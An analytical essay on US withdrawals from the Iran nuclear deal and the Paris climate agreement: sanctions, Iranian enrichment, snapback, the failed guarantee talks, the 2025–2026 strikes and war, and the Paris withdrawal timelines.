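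The Israeli documents supported less than Trump claimed. The IAEA had already concluded in 2015 that Iran ran a coordinated effort relevant to building a bomb until the end of 2003, with some scattered activity afterward and no credible sign of any after 2009. A US diplomat told the agency in June 2018 that the documents further reaffirmed that finding. They were evidence that Iran had lied about its past, but the negotiators had included inspections in the deal so that they would not have to rely on its honesty.

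Trump's complaint about expiry dates is harder to answer. The limit on centrifuges at Natanz would have begun to lift in January 2026 and the limits on enrichment and stockpiles in 2031, after which Iran could have built a large program legally. Iran's promise never to build a bomb had no end date, and some inspections would have continued, but the breakout time would have shrunk. This was a good reason to seek a follow-on agreement before 2026 but a weaker one to leave in 2018, because leaving gave Iran grounds to abandon, within a year or two, limits it had accepted for 10 or 15 years.

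### How the sanctions returned

The deal had no withdrawal clause. A party could use its complaints procedure to justify no longer meeting its own commitments, but only by claiming that Iran was failing to meet its commitments. Trump did not use the procedure. He ordered the secretary of state to "cease the participation of the United States" and gave officials no more than 180 days to restore every sanction the deal had lifted.

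Restoring the sanctions did not require a vote in Congress. Obama had removed some by canceling executive orders, and Trump could issue new orders. The rest were in statutes that the president had to keep waiving, for between 120 days and a year at a time, so Trump only needed to stop renewing the waivers. The administration gave companies time to wind down their business with Iran. According to a White House summary, sanctions on gold, metals, cars and dealings in Iran's currency returned on August 7, 2018. Those on oil, shipping, ports and foreign banks' transactions with Iran's central bank followed on November 5.

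The administration at first let eight countries keep buying Iranian oil. It ended these exemptions in May 2019, aiming to bring Iran's oil exports close to zero. Over 2019 and 2020 it also ended waivers that had helped Iran comply with the deal, including one that let foreign firms remove enriched uranium above the 300-kilogram limit from Iran. Iran could still have diluted the excess, but the United States was now threatening to punish firms that helped carry out the deal.

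The administration then added sanctions that its successor would find awkward to lift. In September 2019 it listed Iran's central bank as a supporter of terrorism. Lifting a nuclear sanction takes a presidential decision, but Katzman and colleagues explain that removing a terrorism listing might require several agencies to conduct a long review of whether the bank still supported terrorism. Removing it would also expose a president to the charge of being soft on terrorism. The administration gave similar listings to other banks and energy firms.

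### Why Europe could not make up for the American exit

Russia, China and the European parties opposed the exit, and Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, promised to stay in the deal as long as Iran received its economic benefits. Trade with Europe, a large part of those benefits, had grown from $9.2 billion in 2015 to $25 billion in 2017, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Trump Withdraws from the Iran Nuclear Deal*. European governments could keep their own sanctions lifted, but private companies did the trading, and the United States could sanction those companies directly.

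*Trump Kills US Involvement in Iran Deal*, a client note from the law firm Venable, explains that secondary sanctions apply to foreign companies that use the US market. A European manufacturer with customers in both Iran and the United States had to choose between them, and for almost any large company the American business was worth far more. Banks were even more exposed because they need access to dollars. A company with no American business would still struggle to trade with Iran if its bank refused to handle the payments.

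The European Union first tried to change this calculation by law. In 1996 it had adopted a blocking statute in response to US sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya, and in August 2018 it extended the statute to the sanctions Trump was restoring. The statute forbids European companies to comply with the listed sanctions without the European Commission's permission. It also stops European courts from enforcing foreign rulings based on those sanctions, and lets companies sue to recover their losses.

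This put companies under two contradictory laws, and the American one carried the larger penalty. The European law was also easy to avoid, since a company could leave Iran and say the business was no longer profitable. No government could order it to sign a new contract there. The French oil company Total, which had agreed in 2017 to develop part of a huge Iranian gas field, pulled out the same month the extended European statute took effect. It had already said that US banks were involved in more than 90% of its financing.

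In January 2019 Britain, France and Germany made another attempt, setting up a company called INSTEX to run a kind of barter. Suppose a German firm sells medicine to an Iranian hospital while a French firm buys Iranian pistachios. Through INSTEX, the French buyer could pay the German seller, and in Iran the hospital could pay the pistachio farmer. No money would cross the Iranian border, so no international bank would have to handle it.

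This design is weak because it needs trade in both directions. When the American exceptions ended in May 2019, European purchases of Iranian oil ended too, according to Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down*. That left little European money owed to Iran to pay for European exports. Six more European countries joined as shareholders late that year, and INSTEX hired its first real team. It completed its only transaction in March 2020, fourteen months after its founding, a sale of about €500,000 of medication for blood conditions.

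The shareholders closed INSTEX in March 2023, and each side blamed the other. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint statement by Germany, France and the United Kingdom (E3) on INSTEX* (2023) reported strong demand from European exporters and accused Iran of blocking every later deal for political reasons. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman replied that the Europeans had never put money or long-term credit into the channel, according to the Financial Tribune, an Iranian newspaper. Both accounts may well be true. The Europeans did not provide credit, which could have made up for the missing oil revenue. But Iran wanted to sell oil, and it had little interest in a channel that dealt mainly in humanitarian goods, which US sanctions exempted in principle. Even if INSTEX had worked as planned, it would have replaced only a small part of the trade Iran had lost.

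### From compliance to 60% enrichment

Iran kept to the nuclear limits for a year after the American exit, apparently hoping that Europe would find a solution or that Trump would lose the next election. On May 8, 2019, the anniversary of the exit, it announced that it would stop observing the limits on its stockpiles, and it gave the remaining parties 60 days to restore its oil sales and banking links. In July the IAEA confirmed that Iran had exceeded the 300-kilogram limit on its enriched uranium stockpile and the 3.67% limit on enrichment. Iran took further steps about every two months, including work on advanced centrifuges and, in November, enrichment at Fordow.

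These first steps were modest, and Iran said it would reverse them if it got its benefits back. For more than a year it enriched uranium to no more than 4.5%, far below weapons grade, and let inspectors continue monitoring. But its stockpile grew to 2,443 kilograms of uranium by November 2020. That was 12 times the 300-kilogram limit, which is measured in a uranium compound and equals about 203 kilograms of uranium.

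Whether Iran was violating the deal depends partly on how one reads paragraph 26. Iran argued that the restored sanctions entitled it to stop performing its commitments, as it had warned in 2015. Britain, France and Germany rejected this argument in January 2020 and opened the deal's complaints procedure. Paragraph 26 presents the warning as something Iran "has stated", which does not quite mean that the other parties agreed to it. But they had accepted a text that contained the warning, and the United States triggered it by restoring sanctions. Iran seems to have had the better argument about its early steps away from compliance. Its later steps are harder to defend as a proportionate response to lost trade.

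Iran's later steps were much larger. In January 2021, the month Joe Biden became president, it began enriching uranium to 20%. In February it cut back inspectors' access, and in April, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, it began enriching to 60%, a level for which it had no plausible civilian need. The IAEA estimated that on June 13, 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, Iran had about 9,900 kilograms of enriched uranium, including about 441 kilograms at 60%. By the agency's yardstick, the 60% material would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. In May, US military intelligence had said that Iran could probably produce the material for a first bomb in less than a week.

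Under the deal, Iran would still have been limited in June 2025 to 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67%. This is the simplest argument against the withdrawal, and it is a strong one because Iran was complying when the United States left and for a year afterward. But it does not prove that the withdrawal caused everything that came later. Iran accumulated all of its 60% uranium after Trump had left office, during and after negotiations with a US administration that wanted to return to the deal. Those talks failed partly because Iran demanded a guarantee against another withdrawal. Sabotage and assassinations inside Iran also strengthened the Iranian politicians who wanted a larger program. Iran might eventually have cheated or left on its own, though nothing in the inspectors' reports up to 2018 suggests that it was about to.

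The withdrawal also failed by the administration's own standard. Trump predicted that Iran's leaders would want "a new and lasting deal" covering missiles and regional conflicts as well. When he left office in January 2021, there was no such deal, and Iran was closer to a bomb than when he announced the withdrawal.

### The attempt to use snapback in 2020

A UN ban on selling arms to Iran was due to expire on October 18, 2020, five years after the deal took effect. The Trump administration proposed extending it, but the Security Council rejected the proposal in August. The administration then tried to use a provision of the deal, although it had already withdrawn from it.

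Resolution 2231 included a procedure, usually called snapback, for restoring the old UN sanctions if Iran broke its commitments. A "JCPOA participant" (JCPOA stands for Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the deal's formal name) could notify the Security Council of significant non-performance. The sanctions would then return unless the council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. A veto, which normally blocks sanctions, would therefore restore them, so one Western power could act alone and Russia and China could not stop it.

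In August 2020, Pompeo notified the Security Council that Iran was in breach of the deal. He argued that the United States still had its rights under Resolution 2231, despite having left the deal, because the resolution listed it as a participant and nobody had amended the list. Thirteen of the council's 15 members objected, including Britain and France, which agreed that Iran was in breach. They held that the United States had stopped being a participant when it left the deal.

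The American reading of the list had some basis, because a political commitment and a Security Council resolution are separate instruments, and leaving one does not automatically change the other. But Trump's memorandum had ordered officials to "cease the participation of the United States", and the Congressional Research Service had questioned as early as July 2018 whether the country could still use the procedure. The deal also required a complaining party to describe its good-faith efforts to settle the matter first through the joint commission, whose meetings the United States no longer attended. Fairness was also a problem, since Iran had stopped performing after the United States did, and largely because of it. The International Court of Justice had faced a similar problem in the Danube case, when Hungary tried to rely on a breach that its own violations had helped cause.

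No court had the power to decide whether the United States could still use the snapback procedure to restore UN sanctions after leaving the deal, so the outcome depended on other governments. On September 19, 2020, Washington declared that the sanctions were back in force. The UN secretary-general wrote that he could not proceed, almost no other government enforced the sanctions, and the arms ban expired on schedule in October. The administration instead used an executive order, which needed no other government's agreement, to threaten secondary sanctions on anyone who helped sell conventional weapons to Iran. Biden's administration withdrew the snapback claim in February 2021. Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, used the procedure themselves in 2025.

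## Iran's demand for a guarantee against another withdrawal, 2021–2026

Joe Biden became president in January 2021 intending to rejoin the Iran nuclear deal, which Donald Trump had left in 2018. Talks on a return opened in Vienna that April, and Iran wanted a guarantee that the United States would not leave again. American officials replied that no president could give one, and the two sides spent much of the next 17 months discussing substitutes. These talks were probably the clearest recorded attempt to negotiate protection against a future government. The attempt failed, and by 2026 the United States and Iran were at war.

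### What Iran asked for in Vienna

Much of what outsiders know about the talks comes from officials who spoke anonymously. Crisis Group's *The Iran Nuclear Deal at Six* (2022), for example, draws on more than 50 interviews. The report is well informed but not neutral. Crisis Group, which works to prevent wars, had supported the deal, and its former president, Robert Malley, led the American team.

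According to Crisis Group, Iran wanted assurance that the United States would neither leave the deal nor keep undermining it with new sanctions. Its reasons were partly commercial. Iran would have to cut back its nuclear program within months, but its benefits depended on foreign banks and companies making commitments lasting years. An Iranian official said in September 2021 that no international bank would work with Iran without a guarantee. A company that expected sanctions to return in 2025 would be unlikely to sign a ten-year contract in 2022, so the fear of a withdrawal could deprive Iran of much of the deal's benefit even if the United States never withdrew.

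The conservatives who took over Iran's presidency in August 2021 also had a political reason to demand a guarantee. They had called the previous government naive for trusting Washington, and they would have no moderates in office to blame if a revived deal collapsed.

Iran's request became more modest, at least in form. In the spring of 2021 it wanted a legally binding commitment. *Tehran Suggests US Congress Commits To JCPOA As A Guarantee* (Sinaiee, 2022) reports that in February 2022 Iran's foreign minister, Hossein Amir-Abdollahian, suggested that parliaments or their speakers, including the US Congress, declare their commitment to the deal "in the form of a political statement". By that summer Iran was focusing on economic benefits that would outlast an American exit.

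A State Department official answered Iran's demand in April 2021 by saying, "There is no such thing as a guarantee." Biden's team argued that under the Constitution a sitting president cannot speak for a future one, according to Iran International, a Persian-language news organization based in London. Ali Shamkhani, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, used this argument to taunt the US president, describing him as "lacking authority" in a tweet quoted in Al-Monitor's *Iran wants guarantee that US won't quit nuclear deal again*.

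The United States was correct that Biden could not bind his successors with anything he signed alone. This was very nearly true of a treaty too, because presidents had left the ABM and INF treaties without asking the Senate, which had approved them. Under US practice, no legal form of agreement could provide the guarantee Iran wanted.

A statement by Congress would not have bound anyone, but it might have led a future president to expect opposition to withdrawal. Biden could not secure one because senior Republicans were already saying that they would scrap a revived deal. In May 2022 the Senate also voted 62 to 33 for a nonbinding resolution against removing a branch of Iran's armed forces from the US terrorist list. The Democratic speaker of the House could perhaps have issued a declaration, but Iran would have learned little from it about what Republicans would do.

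### Substitutes for a guarantee

Iran also asked for a promise covering only Biden's term, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Revealed* (2021), which relies on unnamed Western and Iranian diplomats. The diplomats said that Iran made the request in May 2021 and that the White House declined, citing legal obstacles. By their account, the White House instead offered changes to the text that fell short of a legal commitment. A senior US official, also unnamed, called this account of the talks misleading.

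If the diplomats were right, legal obstacles do not fully explain the refusal. Biden could not promise that Congress would pass no new sanctions, but he could have made commitments about how he would use his own powers. Doing so would have given up some leverage for negotiating the "longer and stronger" deal that he hoped would follow a revived one. Iranian and some European officials suspected that he wanted to keep the threat of sanctions for those talks.

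On October 30, 2021, in a joint statement with the leaders of Britain, France and Germany, Biden made a political commitment to keep the United States in full compliance with the nuclear deal as long as Iran did the same. By then Iran's new chief negotiator was saying that a guarantee lasting three or four years would not be enough.

It was also unclear what such a promise would cover. Crisis Group's *Is Restoring the Iran Nuclear Deal Still Possible?* (2022) quotes an Iranian official complaining that Biden had already imposed more than 100 new sanctions and would not rule out more. An American official answered that the US would of course impose new sanctions if Iran targeted US personnel, and that doing so was consistent with the deal.

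Iran could also protect itself by keeping its equipment. Its IR-6 centrifuges had more than five times the enriching power of the older model on which the 2015 limits were based. Western negotiators wanted Iran to put these machines in sealed storage, destroy the electronics that ran them and shut the assembly lines. Iran thought that destroying anything went beyond its obligations under the deal. If it kept both the machines and the electronics, it could resume enrichment fairly quickly after another American exit. In a Reuters report of February 2022, carried by Ynetnews as *Draft nuclear deal*, an unnamed Middle Eastern diplomat and an unnamed Iranian official indicated that Iran would settle for permission to enrich to 60% again if the United States violated the agreement.

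Although these arrangements would not have bound anyone in Washington, they would have made withdrawal riskier, since a president who left could expect a nuclear crisis soon afterward. For the other powers, the drawback was that the equipment would be just as useful to Iran if Iran cheated. Crisis Group judged that negotiators could hardly restore the one-year breakout time, the main achievement of the 2015 deal, unless Iran destroyed the electronics and closed the assembly lines. This dispute does not seem to have ended the talks, however, since a nearly final text of March 2022 set out how Iran would reduce its program.

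The United States conceded more on protecting foreign companies. When it restores sanctions, it usually gives companies 90 to 180 days to end their business with Iran, and US officials told Crisis Group that they had agreed to a longer period. According to Iran International, a text that the European Union circulated on August 8, 2022 set the period at one year. Under that text, if a president had withdrawn in March 2025, a European firm could have kept trading with Iran until March 2026 without American penalties.

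This was the only substitute that would have restricted a later president's use of sanctions, but the restriction would have been part of the same nonbinding deal that the president was abandoning. A year was also too short for the investments Iran most wanted. It would help a trader collect payment for goods already shipped, but an oil company developing a gas field needs many years to recover its money. Iran replied on August 15 that the text did not satisfy its concerns about economic guarantees.

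The United Nations offered Iran limited protection. The Security Council had endorsed the 2015 deal, but Trump still left it. A US return to the deal would have increased one risk for Iran by restoring Washington's right to use snapback, the procedure for reimposing UN sanctions. The United States had tried to invoke it in 2020, after leaving the deal. In 2026, negotiators proposed a stronger measure, a binding Security Council resolution endorsing a final agreement. The resolution would have bound the United States under international law whoever was president, but Washington could still have vetoed enforcement by the council.

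### Why the 2022 text failed

The parties came closest to an agreement in early March 2022. On March 5, days after invading Ukraine, Russia demanded that Western sanctions not affect its trade with Iran, and the European Union soon halted the talks. Russia dropped the demand within weeks, but full negotiations did not resume until August.

Three disputes remained. Iran wanted the IAEA to close an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites, whatever the inspectors found. It also wanted relief from the terrorist listing of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of its armed forces. The third dispute was over whether sanctions relief would last, which Crisis Group thought was perhaps the hardest of the three.

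*Iran Nuclear Deal Negotiations Reach Final Stage* (Davenport, 2022) describes the last exchanges. Josep Borrell, the EU's foreign policy chief, called Iran's August 15 proposals on economic assurances "reasonable". The United States responded on August 24 and said gaps remained, while Israel's prime minister urged it to abandon the talks. Iran replied in early September with a text that Washington considered a step backward, and the negotiations stalled.

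The deal may have been worth having for Iran even without a guarantee. Crisis Group cites an estimate by Bijan Khajehpour, a specialist on Iran's economy, that sanctions relief lasting only until 2025 would still produce more growth and less inflation than no deal. Some Iranian officials argued that businesses had adapted to sanctions and would suffer more from a brief recovery followed by another shock. Crisis Group thought Iran's leaders were more worried about political embarrassment than about money. Their worry about 2025, which an Iranian negotiator had named as the danger point, proved justified when Trump returned to office that January.

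### The strikes of 2025 and the European snapback

Trump opened his own talks with Iran in April 2025. According to a Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025), Washington pressed for a deal within 60 days and turned down an Iranian proposal for investment in Iran's nuclear industry. American investment might have worked as a modest guarantee, because a later president who restored sanctions would have hurt American companies.

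Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined later that month. The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) concludes that the strikes stopped Iran from enriching uranium to near weapons grade but that key materials and technology survived. Iran then barred inspectors from the bombed sites. The attacks also showed that centrifuges are unreliable as insurance, because an adversary can destroy them.

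Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in late August 2025, shortly before the right to use it expired. On September 28, the old UN sanctions returned and the European Union restored its own, according to *NUCLEAR AGREEMENT*, a page from the EU's diplomatic service. Because no veto could stop it, the procedure still worked after ten years and several changes of government. But it protected the other powers against Iranian violations, and Iran had no comparable remedy when the United States left.

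### The 2026 war and the Islamabad memorandum

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, while nuclear talks were under way. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated, including against targets in Gulf states, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil and gas. Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire on April 8 and mediated talks on a broader arrangement. Iran now had to worry about another attack as well as another round of sanctions. In late May, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing unnamed officials and diplomats, reported that the two sides were discussing a nonaggression pact.

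On June 17 Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a 14-point document known as the Islamabad memorandum. Burke (2026), in *What's in the 14-point US-Iran peace plan?*, lists its terms, which included these:

- Both countries would end military operations and negotiate a final deal within 60 days, with extensions by mutual consent.
- The United States would lift its naval blockade, issue waivers for Iranian oil exports and release frozen Iranian funds.
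- In the final deal, the United States would end all its sanctions, and a binding UN Security Council resolution would endorse the result.
- Iran reaffirmed that it would not develop nuclear weapons and agreed to dilute its highly enriched uranium under IAEA supervision.

The order of these steps partly compensated for the missing guarantee. Talks on the final deal would begin only once the two sides had started carrying out the ceasefire, the reopening of the strait, the oil waivers and the release of funds. In Vienna, Iran had asked the United States to move first and allow several months to check that sanctions relief was working, but Washington had refused to wait that long. Now Iran would receive some benefits before settling the future of its enrichment program. But the memorandum was nonbinding, and a president could stop issuing oil waivers at any time.

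The arrangement soon broke down. About two weeks after the announcement, the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships in the strait and retaliated, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026). Negotiators still met in Doha at the end of June. But Takeyh's *Trump's Iran Deal May Be Over* (2026) describes how the ceasefire collapsed within four weeks of the signing. By then the Revolutionary Guards had resumed attacks on commercial shipping, American forces had struck Iran again, and Trump had told Congress that the United States was back at war. He later announced a new blockade.

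The memorandum collapsed partly because of its wording. Iran had promised free passage for only 60 days, and Takeyh reads the text as apparently allowing Iran to charge tolls afterward, in conjunction with Oman. A guarantee against withdrawal by Trump's successors would not have helped, because Trump signed the memorandum and was still in office when it collapsed.

Talks never fully recovered. In the fall Vice President JD Vance wrote to Iran proposing direct negotiations, and Iran's foreign minister said there was no need to meet at that stage. On November 12, after Republican losses in the midterm elections, Trump said the United States did not need a deal and told Vance to concentrate on domestic matters. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) adds that the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic that month outside tunnels where Iran is believed to keep its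 highly enriched uranium. Inspectors could not check the material. On December 1 Trump told reporters, "We don't think we need an agreement any longer", according to Xinhua's *Trump says U.S. no longer seeking agreement with Iran* (2026).

### Whether a treaty would have lasted longer

While Trump was negotiating in 2025, two Republican senators argued that he should avoid Obama's mistake by sending any deal to the Senate. Tom Cotton, who had organized the 2015 letter warning Iran that a later president could revoke Obama's deal, said a treaty would be the "most durable and lasting kind of deal". Lindsey Graham wanted Congress at least to review any agreement under the 2015 review law. But he said he had told Secretary of State Marco Rubio that there was "no way" to find 67 votes unless Iran gave up its nuclear and missile programs and its support for terrorism. Both senators' remarks appear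 in Fox News' *'Durable and lasting' Iran deal would be written as a treaty*.

Graham's condition made the treaty route nearly useless as a guarantee for Iran. Iran had refused in Vienna even to discuss its missiles or regional policies, so no deal it would sign could get through the Senate.

The argument returned with the memorandum in June 2026. Republican Senator James Lankford said that a deal needed a congressional vote to "solidify" it for the long term. Vance replied that the administration could temporarily lift some sanctions without Congress, although Trump said he liked the idea of submitting the agreement to Congress. Responsible Statecraft's *The law that could help Congress kill Trump's Iran deal* explains that few members wanted to vote. Many Republicans disliked the diplomacy but did not want to cross Trump, while many Democrats wanted to criticize Trump without appearing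 to oppose peace.

Even if Congress had reviewed the deal, the review law would not have committed it to anything. Congress votes only if members introduce a resolution, and a deal can go ahead without its approval, as happened in 2015.

In *Trump's Iran Deal is Built to Fail* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026), Luke Schumacher makes a broader case for treaties, arguing that ending one does a president serious political damage. He points out that Trump has threatened to leave NATO but has not done so. However, NATO is an unusually favorable example, because it has broad support and a statute has prohibited presidents from withdrawing unilaterally since 2023. George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty with little political damage, and Trump left the INF and Open Skies treaties.

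Treaties may still last longer on average, but perhaps partly because an agreement needs support from both parties to become a treaty. Putting an unpopular deal in treaty form would not give it that support. For Iran, an act of Congress repealing sanctions would probably have been worth more than a treaty, because a president could not then have restored them by letting a waiver lapse. A president could still have imposed new sanctions by executive order. Iran did ask for the repeal of one sanctions law, passed in 2017, but Crisis Group considered this nearly unthinkable in a divided Senate.

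### How much followed from the 2018 exit

The American withdrawal created the demand for a guarantee and started the sequence of Iranian violations that led to 60% enrichment. It explains the failure of the Vienna talks less well. Iran refused to meet the Americans directly, suspended negotiations for five months after its 2021 election and treated an American offer close to Washington's limit as an opening bid. Its dispute with the IAEA was over undeclared nuclear material, which the agency would have had to pursue even if the United States had stayed in the deal.

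Biden's government also contributed by spending its first months deliberating while Rouhani, who wanted to save the deal, was still Iran's president, and by keeping Trump's sanctions in place throughout. Biden's secretary of state, Antony Blinken, later conceded that "sometimes politics gets in the way", Fox News reported.

Israel had opposed the deal from the start, so the US withdrawal did not cause its policy. Iran's two largest increases in enrichment followed attacks it blamed on Israel: the killing of its leading nuclear scientist in November 2020 and the explosion at Natanz. Israel began the bombing of Iran in 2025 and took part in the 2026 attack.

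The 2026 war is the hardest event to trace to the 2018 withdrawal. Trump chose to attack during negotiations, and in November he still called bombing "the only answer" in the long term. By then the conflict was as much about the Strait of Hormuz as about uranium. Takeyh thinks control of the Gulf matters more to Iran's rulers than the nuclear program.

Even so, the exit probably made both wars more likely. Some of the deal's limits were due to expire soon, so a dispute over what should replace them was likely anyway. But Iran would have entered that dispute under inspection and without a stockpile of highly enriched uranium, and the argument for bombing the country would have been much weaker.

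## The Paris climate agreement: two withdrawals and one return

President Donald Trump has taken the United States out of the Paris Agreement twice, and President Joe Biden brought it back in between. Unlike the Iran nuclear deal, the agreement was legally binding and had a withdrawal clause. It also stayed in force without the United States, so Biden could rejoin it in 30 days, whereas he never managed to restore the Iran deal. The next president will probably find rejoining harder, because in February 2026 Trump gave notice that the country would also leave the older treaty on which the Paris Agreement is based.

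### How a president could join without the Senate

The older treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992, commits its members in general terms to preventing dangerous human interference with the climate. The US Senate approved it by 92 votes to 0. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was the first attempt to add binding limits on emissions. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*, an explainer from a specialist climate publication, President Bill Clinton signed the protocol but faced opposition in the Senate, mainly because it did not require cuts from large developing countries such as China and India. President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

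The Paris Agreement, which governments adopted in December 2015, avoided both problems by letting each country choose its own target. Each party must submit a climate plan, replace it every five years and report on its emissions. Those duties are binding, but each government decides what its plan contains and is not legally required to meet its target. The United States was therefore never legally obliged to meet its own target, which was to cut its emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025.

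This design let President Barack Obama join by executive agreement. Michael Gerrard, a climate lawyer at Columbia University, told Carbon Brief that Obama's position was that the agreement imposed no binding legal obligations on the United States and so did not need Senate approval. That is not literally true, because the duties to plan and report are binding. The Center for Climate and Energy Solutions, an environmental nonprofit, argues more carefully that the agreement did not need Senate approval because it elaborates a treaty the Senate had already approved. Members of that treaty already had to report their emissions, and the main addition was targets, which countries set for themselves.

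The features that made the agreement easy to join also made it easy to leave. Obama had joined on his own authority, so a successor could withdraw with less legal controversy than if it had been an Article II treaty. Congress had passed no law to carry out the US emissions target, so there was no law to repeal. The other parties also had little to threaten the United States with. If one side leaves an arms treaty, the other can rearm, but a country that burned more coal to punish the United States would harm itself along with everyone else.

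### Article 28 and the presidential calendar

Under Article 28, a party may not give notice of withdrawal until three years after the agreement entered into force for it, and the withdrawal takes effect one year after the UN Secretary-General receives the notice. The party does not have to give a reason, whereas the ABM and INF treaties required a statement of extraordinary events. The text of Article 28 appears in the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), the depositary's official notice of the second withdrawal.

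The dates below come mostly from a timeline kept by the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program.

| | First exit | Return | Second exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | June 1, 2017 | January 20, 2021 | January 20, 2025 |
| Formal notice or acceptance | November 4, 2019 | January 20, 2021 | January 27, 2025 |
| Effective | November 4, 2020 | February 19, 2021 | January 27, 2026 |
| Days from announcement to effect | 1,252 | 30 | 372 |

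The first exit took much longer than the second because of the three-year bar on giving notice. The agreement entered into force on November 4, 2016, four days before Trump won his first election, so he could not give notice until November 4, 2019, and he did so that day. After the one-year notice period, the withdrawal took effect on November 4, 2020, near the end of his term and the day after he lost the election to Biden.

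The United States was then outside the agreement for 107 days. It did not miss an annual climate conference, because the organizers had postponed the 2020 meeting by a year due to the pandemic.

By January 2025 the three-year bar on withdrawal no longer applied. Even if Biden's return had restarted it, it had expired in February 2024, so Trump only had to wait out the year's notice. As of December 5, 2026, the United States had been outside the agreement for 312 days, almost three times as long as after the first withdrawal. It will presumably stay out until at least January 2029, when Trump's term ends.

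A temporary bar on withdrawal protects an agreement mainly against a president who takes office soon after the country joins. Obama joined in his last months in office, and the bar restrained his successor for almost three years. Biden rejoined on his first day, and any new bar had expired 11 months before he left. A government that wanted the most protection would therefore have to join as late in its term as possible, which seems an odd incentive.

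Trump could also have avoided the bar in 2017 by withdrawing from the 1992 convention, since a country that leaves the convention automatically leaves the Paris Agreement too. The convention's own three-year bar had expired in the 1990s, so if he had given notice in June 2017, the United States would have been out of both by June 2018. Instead, he withdrew only from the Paris Agreement, which took longer but made Biden's return much simpler.

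Biden needed no one's consent to rejoin the agreement. *Biden Administration Reengages with International Institutions and Agreements* (2021), a note from the American Society of International Law, reports that Biden, like Obama, did not seek specific authorization from Congress. Republican Senator Steve Daines called on him to submit the agreement to the Senate. The UN Secretary-General and the European Union welcomed the return. In April 2021, Biden set a new target of cutting emissions to 50–52% below 2005 levels by 2030.

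### Trump's reasons and the replies to them

In 2019 the State Department justified the first exit by citing "the unfair economic burden imposed on American workers". But the United States had chosen its own target. Lawyers disagreed about whether a party could weaken its target, but the agreement had no penalty for weakening or missing one. Any burden on workers came from domestic regulations, which Trump could repeal without leaving the agreement.

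A better economic argument for leaving is that a country pays the whole cost of cutting its own emissions but shares the benefit with the rest of the world, so it has reason to hold back if others do. Resources, a magazine on environmental economics, calls this the free-rider problem but treats it as a reason to stay. Cuts at home are worth making only if other countries make them too, and the Paris Agreement is meant to get them to do so. By leaving, the United States gave up much of its influence over whether they did.

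The administration gave broader reasons for the second exit, and they were less tied to the agreement's terms. The formal notice, *Notification of Withdrawal on Behalf of the United States of America* (Trump, 2025), cites only the president's constitutional authority. Trump has called global warming the "greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world". On that view, no change to the agreement would satisfy him, so there was nothing to negotiate. A White House spokeswoman said in November 2026 that the administration would work with allies to restore "energy abundance".

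In UN Climate Change's *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (2026), Simon Stiell, head of the UN's climate secretariat, replied that the United States would lose manufacturing jobs as other large economies invested in clean energy, and that Americans would pay more for energy, food and insurance. Most of this harm would come from worse climate change or from less investment in clean energy at home, so his arguments count against Trump's climate policy as a whole, and only indirectly against leaving an agreement.

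### What other countries did

No other country has followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement. The only other countries outside it, Iran, Libya and Yemen, never joined. Critics of the first US exit had feared that many other countries would leave. But staying in is weak evidence of commitment, because a government that wants to do less can remain a member and set a modest target.

After the 2017 announcement, the United States remained a party for more than three years and its diplomats kept attending the talks, which the first Trump administration used partly to promote coal. After the 2025 announcement, it was still legally a party when the 30th annual conference (COP30) met in Belém, Brazil, that November, but it sent no delegation. The second Trump administration also worked against climate agreements elsewhere. When the International Maritime Organization was considering measures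 to cut shipping emissions, the administration threatened supporters with tariffs and visa restrictions, and the members postponed the decision.

In February 2018 the European Commission responded to the first exit by announcing that the EU would not sign trade agreements with countries that had not ratified the Paris Agreement. This threat did not keep the United States in the agreement. In July 2025, six months after the second notice of withdrawal, the Commission's president settled on a tariff framework with Trump, although this was a political understanding and not a full trade agreement.

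China's response is hard to separate from its industrial policy. In September 2020, six weeks before the first US exit took effect, Xi Jinping promised that China would be carbon neutral before 2060. China now leads the world in making and exporting renewable energy equipment. But *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* (Gelles and Friedman, 2026), a *New York Times* article, reports that China has not taken over the diplomatic role that the United States gave up. "I don't see a real clear leader," Palau's ambassador to the UN told the newspaper.

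Several governments have weakened their own climate policies since the second U.S. withdrawal began. The EU softened its targets for phasing out gasoline cars and proposed slowing some of its emissions cuts. Canada dropped its consumer carbon charge and canceled a planned cap on oil and gas emissions. New Zealand lowered its target for methane, and Brazil moved to expand offshore drilling. Nepal's finance minister, Swarnim Waglé, said that other countries retreat when the United States seems to withdraw. He may be right, but each of these governments also had domestic reasons, such as fuel prices or struggling carmakers. Britain and Japan, however, have continued with their plans despite the U.S. withdrawal.

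### States, donors and the funding gap

The governors of California, New York and Washington responded to the 2017 announcement by forming the US Climate Alliance, whose member states promised to meet their share of Obama's target. After the second exit, Gina McCarthy, Biden's former climate adviser, led 120 mayors, governors, business leaders and others to COP31, the November 2026 conference in Antalya, Turkey. Nineteen members of Congress also went, and their leader, Sean Casten, said they would serve an "important diplomatic function", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US lawmakers to attend climate summit in southern Türkiye*. None of them could negotiate or vote for the United States. However, states control much of energy policy, and the environment minister of the Marshall Islands said in Antalya that state and local decisions could make a major difference.

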